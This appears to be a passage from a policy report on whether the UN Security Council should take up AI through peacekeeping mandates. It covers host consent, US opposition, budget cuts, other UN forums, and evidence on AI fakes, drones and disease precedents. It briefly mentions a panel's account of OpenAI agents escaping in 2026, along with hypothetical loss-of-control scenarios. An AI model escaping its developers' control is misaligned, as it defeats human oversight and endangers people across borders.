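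Host governments also have a growing say over missions, in what the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, describes as a "crisis of consent". The clearest case is Mali, which expelled the UN in 2023. In his 2026 review of peace operations, Guterres proposed formal agreements between the Council, the Secretariat and host states setting out what each must do. These could cover monitoring tools, but critics fear they would put the host's interests first.

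Host governments sometimes spread false information themselves, which complicates consulting them about tools to detect it. Explaining a tool and listening to objections takes little effort and may prevent a mission's expulsion, but if consultation means asking permission, a government could block the tool that would expose it. The members who raised the issue in 2021 spoke of consultation, but a mission that depends on the host government's consent may find it hard to consult without asking permission.

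Unlike the other objections, this one applies only to the operational route, so it is not a reason to keep the Council from discussing AI in countries that have no mission. It also differs from the free-expression objections to resolution 2686, which were based on a fear that governments would have too much power over speech.

### American opposition to central control

The United States objects to international control of AI in any forum. Its delegate told the Council in September 2025 that it totally rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI governance. He argued that too much regulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangers progress.

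In June 2026 the United States did not attend the first UN talks on military AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the US objection to a new global structure when the Council discussed frontier AI that September. As of early December 2026, his speech seems to be the latest detailed statement of the American position in the Council.

A reasonable argument against a single world regulator is that nobody yet knows which rules for advanced AI will work, so it could impose a mistake on every country at once. Governments that want AI for censorship could also gain influence over it. National regulators can try different approaches and copy the ones that work. The weakness of this argument is that if one country's rules failed, an escaped AI system or an engineered disease would not stay within its borders.

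Moving AI from the Council to the General Assembly would address Brazil's and Egypt's objections but not those of the United States. A mandate clause, however, would not create a regulator. As penholder on South Sudan, the United States drafted the 2026 task of investigating false and falsified information, a year after removing wording it disliked. It might accept a clause on forged recordings for the same mission even if it vetoed a general resolution on AI. Such a clause could still be cut in the American campaign for shorter mandates.

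### Christmas-tree mandates

Diplomats call a mandate a "Christmas tree" when Council members have added too many tasks to it. The complaint was common in a March 2025 Council debate on the future of peace operations, according to the United Nations account. China's delegate wanted to end "the strange phenomenon where every mandate renewal leads to expansion". Algeria said that some missions had so many responsibilities that they could not concentrate on any. Russia complained of missions that stay for decades and cost billions of dollars. Guterres spoke of a "persistent mismatch" between what the Council asks for and what missions have.

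An AI clause would add another task to an already overloaded mandate. A human-rights officer who spends the morning tracing a suspicious recording has less time to interview survivors of an attack. In the same debate, however, Britain said that peacekeepers must be trained to deal with cyberwarfare and disinformation. Supporters of an AI clause would say that such work is part of the core task of protecting people.

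UN officials are moving towards the critics' preference for narrower mandates. The 2026 review recommends "focused and adaptable mandates", according to UNMAS's *5 Facts about the future of UN peace operations*. Global Observatory's *The UN80 Proposals on Peace and Security* (2025) describes an earlier report in which Guterres suggested moving some civilian work, such as child protection and the rule of law, to other parts of the UN.

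Members are less consistent about keeping mandates short when they negotiate a particular mission's mandate, and their positions apparently depend on the host country and on who drafts the text. At the South Sudan renewal in April 2026, Britain, France, Greece and Latvia supported the American push for a more focused mandate. China and Russia, which have both criticized overlong mandates, abstained and warned that the narrower text and lower troop ceiling could weaken the mission, according to The Radio Community's *UN renews UNMISS mandate as South Sudan seeks role change*.

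The same argument applies to how long a mandate lasts. In November 2025 the United States asked to renew the mission in the Central African Republic for six months. All the other members wanted a year (Security Council Report, 2025), and the United States gave way but abstained. Twelve months later the Council agreed unanimously on another full year. Six-month terms would double the opportunities to propose AI wording, but also the opportunities for a mission's opponents to close it.

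For Abyei, the United States chose to set conditions instead. The 2025 mandate tied the mission's future to progress by Sudan and South Sudan on security and political commitments they had long delayed, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN extends peacekeeping mission in Abyei for another year*. A mission under such conditions could close because two governments had failed to set up a joint police force, for example, even if its reports on false information had been very useful.

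### A smaller and poorer vehicle

Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Council in September 2025 that there were 11 missions, according to the United Nations. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian financial news site, gives the same number for 2026, but the missions have shrunk. *UN peacekeeping in crisis* (Adebajo, 2026) reports about a quarter fewer uniformed peacekeepers in June 2026 than two years earlier.

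| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping missions | 11 (September 2025) | 11 (2026) |
| Uniformed peacekeepers | 60,081 (June 2024) | 44,208 (June 2026) |
| Military ceiling in South Sudan | 17,000 | 12,500 (April 2026) |
| Military ceiling in the Central African Republic | 14,046 (November 2025) | 12,000 (November 2026) |

Peacekeeping missions are short of money mainly because of unpaid dues. Every UN member owes a fixed share of the peacekeeping budget. In October 2025 Guterres asked missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home a quarter of their troops and police because the money had not arrived. By April 2026 the shortage had left the South Sudan mission with little more than half of its authorised soldiers. Later that year the force commander in the Central African Republic told the Council that missing funds were affecting work on the ground, according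 to the UN's *Security Gains in Central African Republic Must Translate to Political, Economic Success*.

The Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion for the year from July 2026, 10 per cent less than before. Unpaid peacekeeping dues come to about $3.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of that budget. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes more than $2.3 billion of the debt to the United States, while Adebajo gives $2.9 billion. The two figures may be from different dates. By either figure, the United States, which most wants missions to shrink, is also contributing most to that through its arrears. It paid $827 million in September 2026, but only $102 million of that was for peacekeeping.

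An accounting rule had been making the shortage worse. When a government paid late, missions ran short of cash and put off spending. This left a surplus on paper at the end of the year, which the UN had to credit to all members, including the late payer. Those credits reduced what members owed the next year, so the UN started that year with even less.

UN managers warned that they would have to return about $1.3 billion in unspent funds in 2027, across the regular and peacekeeping budgets. In mid-2026 the General Assembly agreed that the UN would stop "returning" money it had never collected. The United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds* says this averts an imminent collapse but that non-payment remains the root of the problem. When Guterres presented the 2027 regular budget in October, the UN was still warning that greater efficiency would not end the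 cash crisis, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

Several of the missions whose work on false information made the operational route look promising have closed or are closing. The mission in Mali closed in 2023, the political mission in the Yemeni port of Hudaydah ended in March 2026, and the drawdown in Lebanon begins this month. The Council has not created a new peacekeeping mission in more than a decade. The United States has been more willing to back forces outside UN peacekeeping, such as the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti and the stabilisation force in Gaza, and their mandates may not use the language agreed for peacekeeping.

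Peacekeeping mandates can probably still accommodate a sentence on AI-related harms. Adding one is easy, and the Council still renews mandates regularly while adopting little else. Adebajo counts 44 Council resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and only 17 in 2026 by late September, so mandate renewals probably make up a growing share of what the Council adopts.

A sentence on AI-related harms in a peacekeeping mandate would help the Security Council learn about AI only if mission staff collected recordings, tested them and compared cases across countries. A mission that cannot afford its patrols will not make that work a priority. Supporters would do better to ask for something cheap, such as one extra field in the incident database, than for a new task with its own specialists.

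### The other forums

Governments that want AI kept out of the Council can point to several places for it in or around the General Assembly.

| Forum | Subject | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Evidence about AI outside the military | Expert reports |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governing AI outside the military | Discussion between governments |
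| Talks on military AI | AI in targeting, command and other military uses | Options for the Assembly |
| Global Mechanism | The security of digital networks and how states behave on them | Voluntary norms and practical cooperation |

The panel and the Dialogue come from the Pact for the Future. The panel has already been useful, since it published the account of the OpenAI agents' escape that governments had in September 2026.

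Talks on military AI are newer. Governments and experts met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices. They discussed systems that pick out targets, including one that American forces used during air strikes on Iran earlier that year. Many speakers said that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, and some warned about AI in nuclear command. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Participants reached no consensus on any of them, though most thought more talks would help.

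The Global Mechanism is the most established of the four, although it began only in 2026, as the permanent successor to a series of temporary groups. Digital security has been on the Assembly's agenda since 1998, and those groups produced 11 voluntary norms for states and set up the directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. More than 120 countries had joined the directory by October 2025. If hackers in one country attack a hospital in another, the victim's government can use the directory to find out whom to call.

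Together, these forums cover most of the broader AI risks, at least as subjects for discussion, but they are less suited to harms in conflict zones. An armed group's forged recording of a UN commander, for example, is hardly a matter of civilian AI governance, and it is neither a weapon nor a network intrusion. The C34 could take it up, but it would fall outside the other forums' remits. The case for other forums is therefore strongest for loss of control or AI in nuclear command, and weakest for the harms that missions already deal with.

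### Whether anyone else can bind states

Supporters of a Council role reply that these bodies, unlike the Council under Chapter VII, cannot order governments to act. Security Council Report adds that the Assembly usually decides by consensus, which can produce weak texts after long negotiations. For instance, states removed a draft section on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, from the Pact for the Future before adopting it.

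The reply is correct about the law, but it leaves out treaties. The Assembly can sponsor a treaty, which binds every state that ratifies it. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, which 72 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Treaties are slow, and the states that matter most can decline to join. But those states may also be permanent members of the Council, where they can veto a binding order.

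Some objectors' conduct is harder to excuse. Russia says AI belongs in more inclusive forums, but it firmly opposed any binding measure in the inclusive talks in Geneva. The United States did not attend. Both governments seem to care less about the choice of forum than about avoiding new obligations. Brazil and Egypt may sincerely prefer the Assembly and still find that it cannot deliver the rules they want.

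The Council's power to bind states would be most valuable in an emergency. If an advanced AI system escaped, the Global Mechanism's directory could help officials reach one another within hours, but only the Council could require every state to disconnect the affected machines. To do so, it would need to avoid a veto and have enough technical advice to identify the machines. It could act without an AI clause in any peacekeeping mandate and without first claiming a general right to regulate AI.

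## How much of the harm to peacekeepers and civilians is caused by AI

People who hope that missions could teach the Council about AI, and those who fear that the lesson would be too narrow, both assume that missions already face harm from AI. Much of the harm missions face involves false information. This counts as harm from AI only if a false story helped cause it and AI made that story more convincing or more widespread than it would otherwise have been. The UN has some evidence that false stories contribute to violence, but it has published very little about whether AI helped create or spread them.

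### What peacekeepers report in surveys

The UN Department of Peace Operations has surveyed its personnel about false information at least twice. The Global Observatory's *Disinformation Is a Growing Threat for UN Peacekeepers* (2022) and the UN Secretary-General's policy brief *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023) report different parts of the 2022 results. Miyashita and Sundelin's *Weapons of war* gives figures for 2025.

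| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Effect of false information on carrying out the mandate | 41% critical or severe, 70% at least moderate, 29% minor or none |
| Early 2022 | Effect on peacekeepers' safety | 45% critical or severe, 75% some impact, 25% minor or none |
| 2024 or 2025 | Whether false information was becoming more common (four largest missions) | 44% saw an increase |
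| 2025 | Effect on peacekeepers' work | 68% moderate to severe |
| 2025 | Effect on peacekeepers' safety | 76% moderate to severe |

The 75 per cent figure for 2022 apparently includes everyone who called the effect moderate, since the other 25 per cent reported a minor effect or none. It does not mean that three-quarters of peacekeepers felt in direct danger.

The date of the 44 per cent figure is uncertain. UN Peacekeeping's page *Information Integrity and Harmful Information* now gives 2025, but an earlier copy gave 2024, and Security Council Report also uses 2024. The figure is less alarming than the others because most of the people surveyed in the four largest missions did not report an increase.

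None of these publications says how many people answered, so outsiders cannot judge how well the answers represent tens of thousands of soldiers, police and civilians. The published questions do not mention AI.

The surveys are still useful for some purposes, because peacekeepers know whether villagers have stopped talking to them or a crowd has turned back their patrol. If three-quarters of peacekeepers believe that false stories affect their safety, the department has good reason to spend money on the problem.

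But peacekeepers are less well placed to know why people are hostile. A soldier stopped at a barricade may not know whether the people behind it believed a false WhatsApp message or lost relatives in an attack the mission failed to prevent. It is also more comfortable for peacekeepers to blame disinformation than their own mission.

The results for 2022 and 2025 are almost the same, although generative AI became widely available between the two surveys. This is only weak evidence that AI has not greatly increased the harm. The mission in Mali, which faced some of the worst campaigns, closed in 2023, so the two surveys covered different missions. Respondents who already called the effect severe in 2022 also had little room to report that it had become worse.

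### The main incidents

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the Security Council Debate on United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (July 2022), Guterres described a forged letter that accused peacekeepers in Mali of working with armed groups. The letter appeared on Facebook, spread through WhatsApp, and reached the national media. He said the resulting hostility made it harder to protect civilians, but did not link the letter to any attack.

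The mission in Mali had other problems that could explain the hostility. *Disinformation against UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Trithart 2022), a study for the International Peace Institute, found that Mali's government had become a major source of disinformation. Online campaigns grew when mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group arrived in 2021, and researchers traced much of the material to local groups and media with financial ties to Russia. Trithart also reports that posts about the mission tended to be propaganda more than outright lies.

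Nothing in Guterres's account suggests that AI was used to produce the letter. Forging it would have taken little more than a word processor and a copy of the mission's letterhead.

Later that month, violent protests broke out against MONUSCO, the UN mission in the DRC. Civilians and peacekeepers died, and about 400 UN vehicles could not move safely. UN Peacekeeping reports that growing negative sentiment towards the mission "coincided" with the protests, which is weaker than saying that false stories caused them.

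Trithart gives a different main cause, anger at the mission's failure to protect civilians. Peacekeepers made this anger worse when they opened fire at a border post and killed two Congolese people. M23 rebels had also returned to the offensive, and false claims about the mission increased as they did. These claims may well have added to the anger, but people in the eastern DRC did not need them to conclude that the mission was failing.

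The mission's force commander, Marcos Da Costa, warned the Council on 12 July, before the protests, that armed groups were using social media to undermine confidence in the UN and that hostility was already preventing some deployments, according to The New Arab's *UN stresses key communications role to combat disinformation on peacekeeping operations*. But he also said that successive surveys had found that Congolese people had a poor opinion of what the mission did for their security. He did not attribute any of the false stories to AI.

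The fatal attack on UNIFIL, the UN force in Lebanon, at Aqibiyah in December 2022 is harder to explain from public evidence. A disinformation campaign preceded the attack, but UN Peacekeeping's short account leaves out what the campaign claimed and whether the attackers had seen it. The campaign may have encouraged them, but local hostility to UNIFIL could also have produced both the campaign and the attack. AI was probably not a factor, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only the month before and convincing fakes still took some skill to make.

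By early 2025 such tools were cheap and common, so AI is a more plausible factor in the threats against women serving with MONUSCO. M23 launched a major attack that January, and an online disinformation campaign followed. According to Miyashita and Sundelin, people threatened women peacekeepers with rape and other sexual violence at the height of the campaign. The threats affected the women's safety and freedom of movement, which made it harder for them to restore security for Congolese communities.

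The link between speech and harm is more direct here than in the other three incidents, because a rape threat is harmful even if nobody acts on it. It is less clear that false stories led people to make the threats, as the war itself had made many people angry with the mission. Miyashita and Sundelin do not mention AI. Somebody may have used it to write messages or run fake accounts, but a person can type a threat in seconds without it.

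### Evidence that false stories lead to violence

Other cases provide better evidence that false stories can lead to violence. In the eastern DRC, many people believed that foreigners had introduced Ebola to kill or exploit Africans. Trithart reports that rumours about disease sometimes contributed to violence against UN staff and property, including the looting of a MONUSCO office in 2019. In Sudan, harmful information on social media reportedly deepened divisions and contributed to violence that killed dozens of people, according to a 2025 UN report cited by Security Council Report.

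These cases suggest that false stories are most dangerous where people already distrust outsiders or one another. The Secretary-General's policy brief similarly notes that false information and hate speech spread when people feel excluded and unheard. A mission could therefore correct every rumour and still face attacks if it kept failing to protect people.

People have spread false stories effectively without AI for decades. Tchie, Gisler and colleagues, who studied false information and hate speech around UN missions, write that both helped escalate violence in Rwanda and Yugoslavia. In a 1994 report, the Secretary-General noted that propaganda and disinformation were damaging the UN force in the former Yugoslavia.

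A 2020 campaign in the Central African Republic shows how much people can do with ordinary tools. It falsely accused four UN staff members of trafficking weapons, called them "genocidal mercenaries" and urged violence against the mission. UN sanctions experts found that an adviser to the foreign ministry had helped coordinate it, and government officials made it look more legitimate by meeting several of its leaders. AI could not have supplied that official backing, though it could have written more posts for the campaign.

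Many of the fakes in these countries were also simple to make. In December 2021, a member of Mali's transitional parliament was among those who shared a video of a helicopter with a caption falsely claiming that it showed peacekeepers delivering supplies to terrorists. The footage did not need to be altered. Trithart's other examples include mislabelled photographs and fake letters from mission leaders.

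### AI-made fakes in 2025 and 2026

Most of these incidents are from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what people can do with the tools of late 2026. Fact-checkers have since found many AI-made fakes about wars and countries in conflict, though the best-documented ones are not about peacekeepers.

One of the most widely seen probable deepfakes came from the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara that includes Mali. *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines a video in which Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler, appears to criticise how Western media portray Africa. Experts told Full Fact that AI had probably produced it. One version on Facebook was more than 25 minutes long and received 626,000 likes. The video was not aimed at a UN mission, and Full Fact does not link it to any violence, but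 it shows that an AI fake of an African leader can reach a large audience.

AI fakes are also common in the war in Ukraine. A video of a sobbing 23-year-old conscript begging not to go to the front had been online since 2025 and was still circulating in August 2026. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) concludes that AI created the man, most likely from the appearance of a streamer based in Russia.

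AFP Fact Check examined more than 70 accounts that shared similar AI-made videos and images of supposed soldiers in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Such videos often receive millions of views, and some Russian- and Serbian-language print media repeated their content. But AFP Fact Check chose these accounts because they shared AI fakes, so its findings cannot show what proportion of all false material about the war came from AI.

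People also still pass off old footage and photographs as new. In October 2026, social media users shared a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as a strike on Israel (Full Fact, *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel*, 2026). EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, a digest from European public broadcasters, covers a deepfake of Donald Trump threatening Vladimir Putin and old photographs that people shared as images of the conflict in the DRC. Of these two examples, only the DRC one comes from a country with a peacekeeping mission, and it did not require AI.

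There seems to be no well-documented public case in which an AI-made fake led to an attack on UN peacekeepers. Missions have probably encountered some AI-made material by now, because it is so easy to produce. But they have no standard way to record it, so a mission that had seen dozens of fakes might not be able to tell UN headquarters how many.

No independent study appears to have measured how much of the false information in countries with peacekeeping missions is AI-generated. Counting the cases that fact-checkers publish would not be enough, because fact-checkers tend to choose items that are already popular and that they can check. A better study would take a random sample of false stories from social media, messaging groups and radio in one country and try to find out how each one was made.

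Measuring how much of the harm is caused by AI would be difficult. Researchers could sometimes identify a synthetic video from errors in the image or by finding the original material, but they would struggle to show that AI had written a two-line message. They would also need access to private groups and expertise in local languages. The Secretary-General's policy brief notes that existing research is heavily skewed towards the United States and Europe, partly because platforms do not give researchers enough data.

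Because of these difficulties, people probably use AI more than the visible fakes suggest. For instance, al-Shabaab reportedly translated messages with AI, but a reader would see only ordinary text. But using AI does not necessarily increase the harm. If an armed group used a chatbot to write a rumour that one of its members could have written equally well, the chatbot would only have saved that person a few minutes.

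How people get their news also limits what AI fakes can do. In a 2018 survey that Trithart cites, 63 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men in Mopti, in central Mali, had no access to any media. In Abyei, the mission's spokesperson said that false stories and hate speech spread through markets, churches and community leaders instead of "headlines and hashtags".

Online fakes can still harm people where few use social media. The Global Observatory notes that the minority who use it are often the most powerful people in the country, and that a false story may become more potent when a relative or religious leader repeats it offline. Voice cloning could be particularly suited to these places, because people can play a recording on the radio or from one phone to a whole group, including those who cannot read. Cheap translation could also help outsiders write convincing messages in languages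 they do not speak. Both are reasons to expect more harm from AI in future, but they are not evidence that AI has already caused harm.

Supporters of the operational route can say that missions deal with a problem AI is likely to make worse, but missions have not yet brought the Council a body of evidence about AI. Governments that want mandates to stay narrow should not treat the lack of recorded cases as proof that AI is harmless, because missions have hardly begun to look for them.

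### Algorithms that rank and remove posts

AI's share of the harm could be larger if "AI" includes the software that decides what people see online. Most large platforms use algorithms to choose posts that will hold a user's attention. According to the United Nations policy brief, these algorithms have rewarded and amplified false and hateful material because such posts often attract the most engagement. Under this wider definition, AI could have contributed to a campaign even if people wrote all of it.

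The forged letter in Mali shows how hard it would be to measure AI's share of the harm. Facebook's ranking software may have increased the number of people who saw the letter, but people then forwarded it on WhatsApp and journalists reported it. No one could estimate how much difference the ranking made unless Facebook released its data.

AI can also contribute to harm by failing to detect harmful posts. Platforms use automated systems to find posts that break their rules, and the policy brief reports that these systems make many mistakes in English and do worse in other languages. Companies have also put few resources into conflict zones, which are often unprofitable markets. A call to attack a village may stay online because the software handles the language poorly and nobody at the company is checking. Miyashita and Sundelin add that many platforms have recently relaxed their rules or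 cut moderation.

These harms are better documented than harm from AI-made fakes, but they would not help much in bringing broader AI risks to the Council because they concern how a few companies run social media. A rule that made Facebook employ more moderators, for example, would do nothing about an advanced system that escaped its developer. These harms also suggest that a mission asking whether AI was involved in an incident should find out how a story spread as well as who or what produced it.

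### Armed drones

A drone attack on the UN logistics base at Kadugli in December 2025 killed six peacekeepers. It was deadlier than any of the four incidents linked to false information, except perhaps the 2022 protests. MONUSCO had also come under attack from drones carrying explosives in February 2024.

The MONUSCO drone attack is easy to confuse with another attack on the mission that month. On 2 February, suspected M23 fighters shot at a UN helicopter during a medical evacuation and wounded two peacekeepers, according to UN Peacekeeping (2024). Its account does not mention drones.

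A drone does not need AI to find and hit a target. The table lists four ways an armed drone can find and hit one.

| How the drone reaches its target | Role of AI | What investigators might find |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers it by live video | None needed | A link to the pilot's controls |
| An autopilot flies it to stored coordinates | None needed | A navigation receiver and the coordinates |
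| Software follows a target that a person has chosen | Recognising the target during the approach | A camera, a processor and recognition software |
| Software chooses the target | Recognising and selecting the target | Similar parts, with no sign that a person chose the target |

The public accounts of the attacks on MONUSCO and at Kadugli do not mention AI. The logistics base at Kadugli stays in one place, so the attackers could have programmed its coordinates into an ordinary autopilot. The drones in the DRC may have been simpler still, since people can fit explosives to commercial models and fly them by hand. The attackers could still have used AI, but neither attack appears to have required it.

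AI could also have helped before the drones took off, for instance by searching satellite images for targets, and investigators would find no trace of this in the wreckage. An attacker would hardly need such help to find a large UN base that local people passed every day, though it might be useful against a patrol that changed its route.

Drones are becoming a much greater danger to civilians. They caused nearly three-quarters of the war deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures in Reuters' *Drones account for nearly three-quarters of Sudan war deaths this year* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that both the Sudanese army and its main opponent, the Rapid Support Forces, had seriously violated the laws of war with drones. allAfrica's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* (2026) reports that attacks now reach far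 beyond the front lines.

On 19 October 2026, drones also struck Abyei, killing at least 30 people, injuring about 59 and starting major fires. Jean-Pierre Lacroix told the Council that these were the first attacks of their kind in the area, according to allAfrica's *Deadly Drone Strikes Mark 'New and Concerning' Threat, UN Peacekeeping Chief Warns* (2026). Older forms of violence were still at least as deadly, since clashes between communities around a market there had killed 124 people the month before.

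The UN already treats drones as a threat, whether or not they use AI. Missions in Abyei, the Central African Republic, Cyprus, Lebanon and the Golan Heights have reported more sightings, and the Secretariat said in its proposed budget for 2026 that peace operations needed equipment to counter drones. The Council has strong reasons to discuss armed drones, but counting every drone attack as evidence about AI would mislead its members.

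In time, though, drones could give missions better evidence about AI than false stories do, because specialists can sometimes examine a crashed drone's processor and software, while a rumour spread by word of mouth leaves nothing to test. If armed groups begin to use cheap drones that recognise people or vehicles, peacekeepers may be among the first outsiders to recover one. The mission would need to keep the parts and send them to specialists, which it could do as part of its existing work on protecting staff and civilians.

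## Whether earlier issues grew from mission mandates into general threats

The operational route depends on the Council moving from treating AI as a danger to missions to treating it as a general danger. HIV/AIDS, climate change and small arms have all appeared in mission mandates and in general debates, so their histories can show whether the Council has made this move before. The test for each is whether concern for missions came first, whether the Council later declared a general threat, and whether it ever acted on causes outside conflict zones.

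Political scientists study such moves as securitisation, the process behind Brazil's worry about AI in the Council. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde stress that an audience has to accept the threat, and they call the thing under threat the "referent object". The referent object is the peacekeepers or the villagers in a debate about voice cloning in South Sudan, but it is everybody in a debate about loss of control over AI. Council members who had accepted the danger of voice cloning would still have to be persuaded of the danger of losing control.

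### HIV/AIDS and the health of peacekeepers

The most promising precedent is *Resolution 1308*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 17 July 2000. Most of its six operative paragraphs are about peacekeepers. The Council was concerned that HIV/AIDS could damage their health and asked the Secretary-General to train them in prevention. It encouraged "interested" governments to plan education, treatment, and voluntary and confidential testing for the personnel they send. It addressed the wider epidemic only in the last paragraph, where it expressed "keen interest" in more discussion of access to treatment.

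But the wider concern came first. On 10 January 2000, with US Vice President Al Gore in the chair, the Council had met to discuss the impact of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. Much of the preamble of resolution 1308 is also about the epidemic worldwide, including a warning that it, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Members started from a danger to whole societies and then wrote operative paragraphs about peacekeepers, over whom the UN had some authority, whereas the operational route assumes the opposite order.

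The warning about stability also falls well short of an Article 39 determination. The Council created no duties for states and instructed only the Secretary-General.

Resolution 1308 helps answer Russia's objection about encroaching on the C34. The committee had already affirmed the need for HIV training in a March 2000 report. Four months later the Security Council welcomed that report and made its own request for training. It also emphasised the roles of the General Assembly and of the Economic and Social Council, the UN body for development questions, which had held a special meeting on AIDS in February 2000. Several UN bodies were therefore working on the subject at once, and the Security Council limited its requests mainly to its own field.

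In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe examined the costs of treating the disease as a security matter. Security language could attract money and political attention, but it could also shift the response from health workers to soldiers and intelligence services, and lead governments to treat their armed forces first. Resolution 1308 gives some support to the last concern, because the Council recommended treatment for peacekeeping personnel but only more discussion for everyone else. The resolution was only one part of the UN response, however. The General Assembly held a special session on HIV/AIDS in 2001, and most of the money for treatment later came through health funds and national programmes.

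When the Council returned to the subject in resolution 1983, in June 2011, it also considered what missions could do for the people around them. It encouraged missions to include HIV prevention and care in their work and to connect this with efforts against sexual violence in conflict. The resolution built directly on resolution 1308, so concern for peacekeepers did widen into concern for civilians. But this took 11 years, and the Council was still dealing with missions and countries in conflict. It has never determined that HIV/AIDS is itself a threat to the peace.

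### Ebola and COVID-19

The Council did determine that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, in resolution 2177 of September 2014, which more than 130 states co-sponsored. The resolutions on HIV/AIDS may have made that determination easier by giving members an example of the Council dealing with a disease.

The events of that summer explain the decision better than the resolution from 2000 does. Ebola was spreading quickly through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, whose presidents had appealed to the UN for help. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both come out of civil wars little more than a decade earlier, and members feared that the outbreak would undo the peace.

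Concern for the peacekeeping mission in Liberia also played a part. In August the Philippines announced that it would withdraw its peacekeepers from the country because of Ebola, and on 15 September the Council extended the mission for only three months. It adopted resolution 2177 three days later. Having a mission in the region probably helped members to take the outbreak seriously, but they recognised a wider threat without first going through years of mandate clauses and reports. Guinea, where the outbreak began, had no peacekeeping mission.

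Resolution 2177 also reached further beyond conflict zones than either text on HIV/AIDS. The Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions, urged them to send medical help, and asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the affected countries. These were recommendations, and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. The Secretary-General initiated the UN emergency mission that coordinated the Ebola response, and the General Assembly welcomed it.

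The Council's response to COVID-19 suggests that it had not been learning steadily from one disease to the next. The pandemic was far larger than the Ebola outbreak and affected every member, yet the Council did not adopt resolution 2532 until 1 July 2020, more than three months after the World Health Organization (WHO) had described the outbreak as a pandemic. The delay was largely because China and the United States disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. The Council then used weaker language than it had for Ebola and concentrated on countries in conflict, as it did again in resolution 2565, on vaccination, in February 2021.

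The HIV/AIDS resolutions therefore seem not to have been the main cause of the Ebola determination, though they came before it. The Council's willingness to act depended on where the disease was and on relations among the permanent members. It acted most decisively on Ebola, an outbreak in three small countries that had no veto.

### Climate change from 2007 to the veto of 2021

Climate change reached the Council as a general subject. According to Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025), Britain convened the first debate in April 2007, and the only formal product on the subject itself is a presidential statement of July 2011. In it, the Council said climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace, and asked the Secretary-General to include information about climate in his reports where it was driving a conflict.

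The clause that supporters cite most often is in resolution 2349 (2017), on the countries around Lake Chad, which the Council adopted ten years after the first debate. The Council recognised that climate and ecological changes were contributing to instability there through water scarcity, drought, land degradation and food insecurity, and it asked governments and the UN to assess these risks. The region was suffering from attacks by the armed group Boko Haram but had no peacekeeping mission, so the clause was not part of a mandate. Drafters put similar wording into the 2018 mandates for Somalia, Mali and Darfur.

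In 2020 Germany drafted a general resolution on climate and security, but shelved it because the United States opposed it. Germany and other supporters then set up an informal expert group on the subject, similar to the one on the protection of civilians. Climate Diplomacy, a website on climate and foreign policy, reports that all 15 Council members and four of the five countries about to join attended the group's first meeting in November 2020. The group discussed Somalia, where the UN mission was the first to appoint an environmental security adviser.

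Council members disagreed despite full attendance. On 13 December 2021, Russia vetoed a thematic draft resolution by Ireland and Niger, India also voted against it, and China abstained. The other 12 members voted in favour, and 113 UN member states supported the text, according to *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies.

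The draft was modest. It asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on what climate change meant for the issues the Council was already addressing, according to TRENDS MENA's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat*. Even so, the three governments that did not support it thought it threatened the division of work within the UN. Madhyamam Online's *India, Russia, China oppose UNSC resolution linking climate crises* reports that they argued the subject should stay with bodies such as the UN's climate convention, the treaty under which governments negotiate cuts in emissions. DIIS adds that they feared the resolution would shift climate finance away from developing countries and infringe national sovereignty.

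By then the Council had been including climate clauses in texts on particular countries for more than four years. Russia and India still did not accept a general clause. The earlier clauses may have helped to win over some of the 12 supporters, although most Council members had long favoured work on climate.

*A Climate for Change in the UN Security Council*, a report from a project with the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, urged Council members to adapt their working methods to climate as a subject that cuts across the whole agenda. Moe (2024), in *From silos to synergies*, finds that work on climate and security advanced through networks in missions and regions, without a thematic resolution or its own budget. This is good evidence that missions can do useful work on a subject that lacks general recognition, but poor evidence that such work eventually leads to that recognition.

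### The climate clauses by 2026

By some measures, the climate clauses had been a success. DIIS counted 11 missions whose work reflected climate change in early 2026. The *CSM 2025 Progress Report* (2026), from the Climate Security Mechanism, a joint UN team, says that most peace operations were in places where climate pressures made their work harder. It also counts more than 80 states in a group of supporters.

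Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast January 2026* (2026) reports that the United States often succeeded during 2025 in removing the words "climate change" from Council texts. The United States gave way in the South Sudan negotiations that May, but not on the later mandates it drafted for Abyei and South Sudan.

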